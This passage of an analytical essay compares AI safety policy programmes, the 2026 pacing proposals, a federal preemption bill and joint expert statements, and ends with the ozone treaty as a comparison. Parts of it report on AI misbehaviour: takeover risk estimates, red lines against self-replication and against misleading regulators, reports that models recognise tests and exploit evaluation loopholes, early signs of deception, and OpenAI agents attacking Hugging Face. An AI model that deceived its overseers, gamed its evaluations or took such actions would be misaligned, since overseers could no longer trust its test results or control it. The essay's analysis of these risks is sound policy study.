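Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of the third programme in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first, with the government closely involved and the laboratories guarded against Chinese spies. A comfortable lead would let them slow down at the most dangerous moment to work on alignment, which neither side could do in a close race without risking defeat. The plan depends on the assumptions that China would otherwise reach superintelligence at about the same time, that the winner would gain decisive power, and that alignment needs some extra months but not decades.

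### Where the programmes conflict

The treaty and the national lead conflict most directly, because China would be a partner in the first and the rival in the second. A government racing to build superintelligence would have trouble convincing Beijing that it wanted everyone to stop. Supporters of a treaty also disagree with supporters of responsible scaling about whether companies should train the next generation of models.

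Safeguards and a lead are compatible until a model fails a safety test while a competitor is close behind. The developer must then break its safety promise or risk its lead. Amodei supports both programmes, but his own figures show how they can conflict. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave even an extra year or two for alignment. But in a passage of the November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he estimated that American companies were rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. The lead alone would therefore not provide the time he wants. China would have to slow down too, by agreement or because it lacked chips, and he advocates pursuing both.

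Some researchers support more than one programme, in sequence. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) gives the position of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group proposed in July to delay superintelligence to 2040. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead.

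So the choice between a treaty and a lead depends partly on predicting what the Chinese government would accept. Alignment researchers have no special expertise on that question, and two of them could agree on every technical point and still support opposite policies.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research treats the options more as levels of effort on a single scale. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank, reports Greenblatt's tentative estimates of the risk of AI takeover. He put it at about 45% with roughly today's level of effort, where perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures, and about 7% with a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since reduced his estimate of the difference. On this view, someone might prefer a treaty but work on company safeguards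 because a treaty seems politically unachievable, so their job would be weak evidence of which policy they thought best.

### Measures that serve all three

Several measures would help whichever programme a government chose, though for different reasons.

| Measure | Use under a treaty | Use under conditional safeguards | Use under a national lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking advanced AI chips | Reveals forbidden training runs | Shows regulators who is building the strongest models | Helps keep chips from rivals |
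| Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Stops a thief from developing the model further | Keeps dangerous capabilities from attackers | Preserves the lead |
| Outside testing | Warns of dangerous capabilities | Helps decide whether a model may go ahead | Tells the government what its companies have built |

Jonas Schuett, who had co-written the survey of catastrophe scenarios, measured support for measures of this kind in 2023. Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, invited 92 experts from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society to take part, and 51 replied. The questionnaire listed 50 things that the laboratories should do. On average, respondents agreed with every one. For five of them, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly:

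- assessing risks before releasing a model;
- testing it for dangerous capabilities;
- having a third party audit it;
- restricting how people may use it;
- "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.

These figures are high for a field that agrees on little else, but the questionnaire covered only measures short of a halt. Its questions were about what AGI laboratories should do, which assumes they will keep trying to build AGI. The item closest to a halt was that laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Someone who wanted to close the laboratories could still agree that they should test their models in the meantime, but could not record the stronger view. Laboratory staff also agreed with the statements more than other respondents did. The survey is good evidence that experts shared a list of minimum precautions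 in 2023, but it does not show whether they thought these were enough.

Companies have since been slow to adopt what the experts endorsed. *The current bottleneck* cites a rating by the non-profit SaferAI in which the highest-scoring company, Anthropic, received 35%. A company that combined the best practices in the industry would have scored 59%. The same essay quotes Buck Shlegeris, who used to think that preventing misalignment would take a fundamental insight. He now thinks that about 40 fairly easy things would remove much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or appetite to do.

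### The pacing proposals of late 2026

Amodei thought the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted to slow AI development, though not halt it, because AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that they seek agreements with authoritarian governments where they could verify compliance.

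Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal by Amodei's company to slow the AI race, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026). Karpf objected that the industry should not police itself, and pointed out that the company was winning that race. More than a thousand employees of AI companies had already asked in July, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), for the tools to slow AI development.

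On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He said the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

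OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, followed within hours. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit that rises only when safeguards improve could hold for years, though this depends on who decides that the safeguards are sufficient.

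A limit also needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word (or part of a word) that actually came next at position $i$, then over $N$ positions:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

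A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit would bar companies from going below a given value until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although he acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

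On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He offered to collaborate on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in this one: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov 2026) found that among openly released reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models. A cap on perplexity could therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, and companies facing a cap would have more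 reason to improve the later stages of training.

Researchers at the AI Futures Project modelled how long Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous capabilities. They estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone these capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Waiting periods would cause longer delays, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate their effect on when superintelligence arrives.

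| Waiting period, if companies kept to it throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | About 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

These figures are medians or single results from one family of models, so their agreement does not independently confirm them. Lifland stresses that his estimates are highly uncertain. The figures also measure only lost speed, whereas Amodei wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work, which could be worth more than three days. Still, 126 days is about a third of the shorter period he said he needed.

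The proposals have brought responsible scaling closer to the halt programme in one respect. Amodei and Kaplan now both oppose letting AI improve itself without human oversight, and the AI Futures Project supports mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The lead programme has also moved a little. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, but Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and endorsing steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

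AI safety researchers agree much less on how far to slow down. Lifland finds waiting periods promising and wants longer ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait so inadequate that he would raise the speed in his metaphor from 50 km/h to 85. The difference between days and years comes from the old dispute over how hard alignment is, which a shared measure of capability would not settle.

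They also disagree about the best kind of limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because assessors cannot yet decide whether a model is safe enough without making contested judgements, as in METR's reviews of Anthropic. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks perplexity is a better basis for a limit than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

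### The dispute over federal preemption

People give up little by supporting slogans about pacing, so a concrete bill that involves a trade-off is a better test of agreement. In 2026, many safety groups rejected such a bill, a federal draft of nearly 300 pages that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte had presented as the Great American AI Act. It offered a more enforceable federal version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI in exchange for preemption, the overriding of state laws.

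The organised groups mostly united against the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, who liked the draft, the advertisements left out its safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He attributes the rejection to tactics. The groups expected a better deal later, and the year before, they had formed a very broad alliance to defeat a moratorium on state AI laws. Most of the alliance's members, such as child-safety groups and labour unions, would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier AI.

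This unity is therefore weak evidence of a common policy. The alliance agreed on what to oppose, partly because its members wanted different things from the state laws. Leicht describes a much wider range of views among the field's potential donors, some of whom want companies to keep their strongest models in-house, while others think gradual public release is the only safe course. He thinks the field has "no stable ask". He has an interest in this diagnosis because he is arguing for more varied organisations, but the three programmes support it.

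People in the field who commented on preemption later in the year did not split cleanly by programme. Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a floor, leave states free to go further in most areas, and not weaken companies' liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He would allow preemption of frontier rules only within the narrowest limits, but sees more room for it on matters such as deepfakes and child safety, where some of the safety groups' allies would least accept it.

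The safety groups may still get the better deal they bet on. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. If Congress then offers strong frontier rules with narrow preemption, the groups will have to choose between the rules and their allies, a choice they avoided in 2026 by refusing the whole draft.

### One policy or common practices

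AI safety researchers don't have a policy enterprise if the term means one agreed policy. They disagree about whether companies should train the next generation of models. Some oppose it, some support it if the safeguards are ready, and others want companies to do it before China does. Cross's requirement of shared goals is only slightly easier to meet. The researchers share the goal of avoiding catastrophe, but some want to halt AI and others want to lead in it.

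The other reading is closer to Haas's own words, "a set of common practices associated with a set of problems", and the researchers fit it much better. People in different programmes want to test models for dangerous capabilities, have outsiders check the results, protect model weights and make companies report incidents.

Even so, the common practices don't cover everyone. Haas tied them to the problems that members apply their professional competence to. Evaluators, security specialists and the policy researchers who design verification fit that description. Much of PauseAI's work falls outside it, because lobbying against preemption or organising a rally draws on other skills.

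The political effects of these practices are a harder problem. Some people who want a halt argue that conditional safeguards make it easier for companies to keep scaling, because each passed test reassures governments. Haas's criterion requires a belief that the shared practices improve human welfare, and someone who sees company testing as permission to continue does not believe that testing does so. Lifland wants a pause but supports mandatory testing, so people who want a halt also disagree about this objection.

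## What joint statements by AI experts show about agreed knowledge

Supporters of rival policy programmes have often signed the same documents. MIRI's treaty proposal cited a joint statement as evidence of a broad consensus in the field. How much agreement such documents show depends on the kind of claim the experts agreed to.

In Haas's terms, agreement on findings (such as that some models recognise tests) and on causal claims would be evidence of shared knowledge. Agreement on a priority, meaning how a problem ranks against others, is closer to evidence of shared values. People can make the same policy demand without sharing knowledge or values.

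The first of the best-known joint statements is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction, followed two months later. In 2024 scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The other two documents are long reports: the Singapore Consensus, now in a second edition by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), and the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

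| Document | Finding | Causal claim | Priority | Policy demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI is becoming competitive with people at general tasks, and nobody can reliably control it | AI that rivals human intelligence can pose profound risks | Make today's systems safer before building stronger ones | Pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months |
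| Extinction sentence, May 2023 | None | None | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI belongs with pandemics and nuclear war | None |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | None about current systems | Misuse and loss of control could grow more dangerous as AI nears human intelligence | Coordinate internationally to avert catastrophe | Five red lines; registration of powerful models; a third of research budgets for safety |
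| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None | None | None | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Misuse has grown, and some models recognise tests | Models that recognise tests can make safety results misleading | A long list of research problems | Almost none, beyond a general call for stronger incentives and accountability |
| Safety Report, 2026 | Capabilities have improved, and reliable testing before release has become harder | Dangerous capabilities could go undetected when models recognise tests | Emerging risks, by choice of scope | None |

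The shortest documents, which attracted the most famous names, contain the least knowledge.

### A letter whose signers disagreed with it

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signers did not help write the letter and learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign.

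The letter's demand is precise, but its reasons are much less so. Its main worries appear as questions about whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take all the jobs, replace humanity or take control of civilisation. A signer could answer no to all four while worrying about only one. The letter's references are equally broad, including both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, although Gebru became one of the letter's harshest critics.

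Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signers of the pause letter why they had signed. The two MIT students emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the contributors. Hardly anyone had signed in the hope of a six-month pause, and most didn't expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warned of. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

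They signed anyway, to give companies an excuse to slow down, to push regulators to act or to get the public's attention. All of them thought AI development was moving too fast and should not be left entirely to the free market. Their remedies ranged from letting outsiders scrutinise training data to regulating advanced AI as strictly as nuclear weapons.

The proportions are unreliable because only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and signers with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. But a few cases like Vardi's are enough to show that someone can sign a long letter without agreeing with its contents.

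### Twenty-two words on extinction

The one-sentence statement on extinction risk avoided this problem by leaving out nearly everything a signer might dispute. It calls mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that he had initiated it. The Center for AI Safety published it with more than 350 initial signers.

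Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the statement was deliberately kept short to unite experts who might disagree about specific risks or how to prevent them (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He didn't want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". He also said that people might object to small details in a longer text (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*). The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and it then spread through the major AI companies. Altman signed it, although he had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical nuance and this statement had even less.

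Signers did not need to agree on how AI would cause harm. Krueger fears that a superintelligent AI whose goals differ slightly from its designers' intentions would take the resources people need to survive. Gillian Hadfield, who also signed, has instead described a collapse of trust in institutions, which would not require a superintelligent AI with its own plan.

The signatories also did not need to agree on the probability of extinction. Hinton's estimate is much higher than Dario Amodei's, and someone with a far lower estimate than either could have signed too, because even a small chance of extinction can justify making its prevention a priority.

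The signers disagreed even more about remedies, and the sentence they signed does not commit them to a pause. Krueger wants governments to slow or pause AI development, and suggested that they could get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Altman and Amodei signed as heads of companies that depend on those chips.

Anyone who thinks the risk is zero would have to refuse to sign the statement, and so would those, like Bender, who think such warnings distract from the harms companies already cause. The consensus is thin because signatories agree that an AI catastrophe is plausible, but not on its probability, mechanism or remedy.

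An AI professor criticised the statement in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*. He knew and respected many of the signers, but wrote that they had given "no tangible scenario" for extinction and so left people alarmed without anything to do. The centre listed eight kinds of risk elsewhere on its website, but he replied that, apart from weapons, it was unclear how any of them could wipe out humanity. He wanted an explanation of how AI could cause extinction, which is the kind of explanation Haas thought governments needed from experts.

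A later survey shows that agreeing with the sentence reveals little about a person's other beliefs. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard whether they agreed with it. Of the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, 93% agreed beforehand. But 43% of the 89 put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment below 40%, so at least 36% of respondents agreed with the sentence while putting the risk below that level. After the talk, the average risk estimate rose by six percentage points and agreement by three, since almost everyone had already agreed.

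This audience had chosen to hear a speaker whose book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so it doesn't represent anyone else. Kestin and Soares also cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the same sentence. That result matters more for Haas's purposes, because a belief that most voters share can't distinguish a community of experts from the public.

### Red lines without measurements

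The Beijing statement is more specific because it came out of a small meeting. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the participants, including Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, spent a day discussing technical and governance questions before agreeing on the text. They met senior Chinese officials the next day. Toby Ord, who attended, told Silicon UK there was "remarkable agreement".

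They agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- "unduly increase its power and influence";
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

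These red lines imply more agreement about causes than the extinction sentence does, since they cover misuse and several steps in misaligned takeover. But whether a system has crossed a line depends on words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which have no measurements attached. The signers left the measurements for later and called for methods to make the lines testable. Six months later, participants in the same series of dialogues met in Venice and called for "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines", according to Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Futurism found the Venice statement detailed about remedies but rather vague about the risks and how they might arise. Participants at another meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, again called for red lines, along with research on AI that is safe by design, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

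Not every meeting of experts has claimed a consensus. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) came out of a 2025 meeting in Athens whose subjects included children's safety, autonomous weapons and human rights. The meeting's organisers wrote that the red lines listed in the report had gathered "notable support" but did "not represent full consensus". This claim is more modest than those in the IDAIS statements, and it probably describes more accurately what most such meetings produce.

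The Statement on Superintelligence makes a single demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It leaves out how a disaster would happen, who would enforce the ban and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, so signers need to agree only on the demand itself. The Future of Life Institute counts 134,015 signatures, more than a hundred times the estimated size of the AI safety field, which makes the statement better evidence of mobilisation than of expert agreement. Yet the prohibition would give experts a veto over superintelligence, and they are deeply divided on whether it can be developed safely.

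### Agreement on questions

The Singapore Consensus shows much more detailed agreement, but mostly about what researchers don't know. The 2025 edition, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, sought to identify technical research areas that people broadly agreed were valuable. For the 2026 edition, the writers combined proposals from the Safety Report and other research agendas, then sent a draft to a 14-member steering committee and everyone attending a conference in Singapore that May. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, and the writers revised the text over several rounds of comments.

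The statement left policy research out of scope, so the participants avoided disputes over treaties and pauses. It also emphasised "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that competing companies and countries can share without losing much. It is easier to agree on such research than on who should stop building which systems.

On loss of control, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues want evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. Researchers can want these results whether or not they expect an AI takeover. Another of the group's priorities is to define "clear, operationalizable red lines", so how to define what scientists had agreed to forbid in the Beijing statement was still a research question two years later.

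The 2026 edition includes findings, and its priorities changed in response to them. It added a fourth area of research, on helping society withstand failures that are not prevented, because incidents of misuse and malfunction had grown. Haas expected members of an epistemic community to refine their ideas in this way when new information appears. But researchers can agree on which questions to study and still expect opposite answers.

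### Findings with their uncertainty

The Safety Report comes closest to a statement of shared knowledge. A team of more than 30 people wrote it under Bengio, who has ultimate responsibility for the text. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups commented on a combined draft. The writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this editorial control with the UN climate panel, where governments approve the summary line by line. Members of the Safety Report's own panel could also record dissent, and Ireland's representative did so, objecting that the interim report of 2024 was too negative in tone.

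The writers make no policy recommendations. They also dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. They word their claims carefully. For instance, they write that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Someone who doubts that the models would help can still accept that claim.

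Bengio, Clare and colleagues handle disagreement over loss of control in a similar way. They treat loss of control as a kind of malfunction, and distinguish risks that already cause documented harm from others that "remain more uncertain but could be severe". They report that models now more often tell tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which is relevant to the dispute but does not settle it. They say AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

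This lets people with opposed views work on one text, but it also means that the report describes the disagreement over loss of control more than it resolves it. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had called the pause letter misleading and its dangers "sci-fi", yet Kapoor was one of the report's writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Hinton and Russell. Some of the evidence is getting firmer. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and early signs of deception were among the new observations.

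### What a signature proves

A list of signers shows the minimum number of people willing to support a text in public. This was useful information in 2023. Krueger recalls that researchers had feared for their careers if they discussed extinction, and Hendrycks wanted to correct the belief that only a handful of people were worried. By signing together, experts learned that respected colleagues shared their concern, which may have strengthened the field's cohesion more than it added to its knowledge.

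A list of signatures can't show what share of experts agree, because it leaves out experts who declined to sign or weren't asked. The number of signatures can also be uncertain. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures on the pause letter within two months, while the Future of Life Institute's own page gives 31,810. The institute had found that people were maliciously adding others' names, and tightened its checks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says that its staff confirmed each signer by email or personal contact. This verifies who the signers were, but doesn't show why they signed.

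The documents also aren't independent evidence of agreement, because the same people were involved in several of them. Bengio and Russell both advised on the pause letter and signed the extinction sentence. Bengio also took part in the Beijing dialogue, helped steer the Singapore Consensus and chairs the Safety Report. Russell sits on the Singapore committee and is a senior adviser to the Safety Report.

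Most signers of the 2023 statements did not help write them. Contributors to the Safety Report could change its text but did not have to endorse it, and according to its disclaimer, the text may not represent the views of any of them, including Bengio. Strong evidence of shared causal beliefs would require experts to work out an account of how a catastrophe could happen and then each sign it. The Beijing statement comes closest, but its signers were a small invited group, and they agreed in more detail on what AI must not do than on what would cause it to do those things.

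## The ozone scientists as a comparison

The signers of joint statements on AI have agreed on little about how a catastrophe would happen. The chemists who first warned about the ozone layer started with a mechanism that other researchers could test in the laboratory and eventually in the air over Antarctica. Their case is a standard example of an epistemic community. The dates fit poorly with the popular account, in which scientists found a hole in the ozone layer and governments responded with a treaty.

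### A mechanism before any measured loss

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are artificial gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. In June 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that CFCs therefore drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine. Two other scientists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had already worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone in a repeating cycle. Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, gives its two steps:

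$$\mathrm{Cl} + \mathrm{O_3} \rightarrow \mathrm{ClO} + \mathrm{O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO} + \mathrm{O} \rightarrow \mathrm{Cl} + \mathrm{O_2}$$

First, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can react with more ozone. Albritton says in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk on the science behind the treaty, that one fragment of chlorine can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

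Predicting the total loss was much harder. In 1976, a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that continued use of CFCs and similar gases would eventually destroy 7.5% of the ozone. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that the panel's successor had raised the figure to 16.5% by the end of 1979, while a British government report doubted that such estimates meant much. Academy updates in 1982 and 1984 lowered the estimate to below the 1976 figure. These were large changes for a number that was supposed to guide policy, but the modellers were revising reaction rates and other inputs within a shared account of the chemistry. Under Haas's test of shared variables and equations, they disagreed about parameters and not about the model.

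Some governments acted on the theory alone. The United States banned CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978, before anyone had measured a change in the ozone layer. In March 1985, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, 20 nations signed the Vienna Convention, a framework agreement for protecting the ozone layer that set no limits on CFCs.

### The hole and its rival explanations

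Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station at Halley Bay was collapsing every spring. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, described the discovery in his testimony to the US Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005). He said that ozone in September and October was about 40% lower than in the 1960s, and that the British team hesitated to publish because the losses seemed too fantastic. American and Japanese satellite data had given no warning because programmers had set the computers to reject readings so far below what the models predicted.

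No model had predicted the hole. Existing theory predicted the heaviest losses high in the stratosphere, but this loss was lower down, over Antarctica, and lasted only part of each year. Farman's team suspected chlorine, and other chemists proposed that reactions on the surfaces of ice clouds were freeing it. Some meteorologists thought rising air, naturally poor in ozone, was displacing the richer air above. A third group blamed the sunspot cycle.

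The chlorine and circulation theories predicted different gases in the hole, as the Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ7. Expedition to Antarctica* explains. Under the circulation theory, the air had risen from below and would be rich in methane and nitrous oxide. If chlorine was destroying the ozone, the air would instead contain a lot of chlorine monoxide, the product of the first step of the cycle.

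In August 1987 about 160 scientists, engineers and technicians gathered in Punta Arenas, in southern Chile, Pamela Zurer reported in *Chemical & Engineering News*. A converted spy plane flew from there into the ozone hole, and on 16 September its instruments recorded chlorine monoxide rising steeply where ozone fell. NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, considers this one of the most compelling pieces of evidence for a human cause. Researchers on the ground in Antarctica also found very little nitrous oxide, which counted against the theory that rising air had caused the hole.

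The results showed that the 1974 theory was right about the source of the problem but not about all of the chemistry. Solomon writes that explaining the hole "radically altered" the earlier understanding, because it revealed how much ozone loss depends on reactions on cloud particles.

### What the dates rule out

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the same day as that flight. They agreed to freeze CFC consumption at 1986 levels and then cut it to 80% of those levels in 1994 and 50% in 1999. The cause of the hole had not yet been publicly settled. When preliminary results from the flights came out about two weeks later, a NASA scientist still described the hole to reporters as a "complex interplay" of chemistry and air movement, according to The Press (1987), a New Zealand newspaper.

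Firmer conclusions followed in 1988. In March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that re-examined all the earlier measurements, reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs were responsible for the hole. In May the expedition's scientists met in Snowmass, Colorado, to compare their full results. *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* reports that these results left no doubt about the role of CFCs. The UN's environment programme, UNEP (1989), listed the cause of the hole among the major findings made since the Protocol was signed.

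Some evidence suggests that research on the ozone hole did influence the treaty. Six days before the signing, JPL's *Chlorine Linked to Annual Depletion of Atmospheric Ozone* (1987) announced new measurements from the previous year that pointed to chlorine as the cause. According to NOAA's history of the flights, their results had an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting. News from the earlier flights may have reached some delegates, but measurements from 16 September can hardly have shaped a text that governments signed that day. Albritton says that negotiators never raised the hole as a reason for the treaty, because scientists hadn't agreed on its cause. Benedick adds that most negotiators considered it an anomaly.

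Scientists hadn't agreed on the worldwide measurements either. Some relied on satellites and vertical profiles, which showed ozone losses roughly where the theory predicted them. Others trusted the older ground stations and pointed out that satellite sensors drift, that volcanic dust distorts the profiles, and that six or seven years is too short to establish a trend.

The negotiators had forecasts for different policies. The models predicted that if CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. They predicted that a freeze would hold the average loss to about 2%, but that losses would still reach 4% at the latitude of Madrid and as much as 7% at that of Oslo. These higher losses were an argument for cutting emissions and not only freezing them. Such forecasts are very close to the kind of advice that Haas thought governments need.

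The discovery of the ozone hole plausibly contributed to the treaty, although it did not settle what had caused the hole. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* calls the hole one of the catalysts for the treaty, and Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, says it influenced the negotiations although it was not officially a topic. The chemical company DuPont had promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if "reputable evidence" showed that they were harmful. It spent a decade denying that such evidence existed, then dropped its opposition to international controls in 1986. Grundmann thinks the hole led to this change. Adler and Haas also held that unexpected damage prompted the search for new advice.

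But the alarm didn't determine the terms of the treaty. In February 1987, almost two years after Farman's paper, the chairman of the negotiations still thought a cut of 10–20% over the next decade was the most anyone could achieve. The conclusive evidence mattered most later, when it led governments to replace the 50% cut with a complete phase-out.

### Agreed knowledge or skilful framing

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, argued that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and "concerned policymakers" gathered information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Its members persuaded some people and took over decision-making channels elsewhere. Their most important success was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because this changed the situation for every other government and company. Haas based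 this account on more than 35 interviews and on UN and State Department files.

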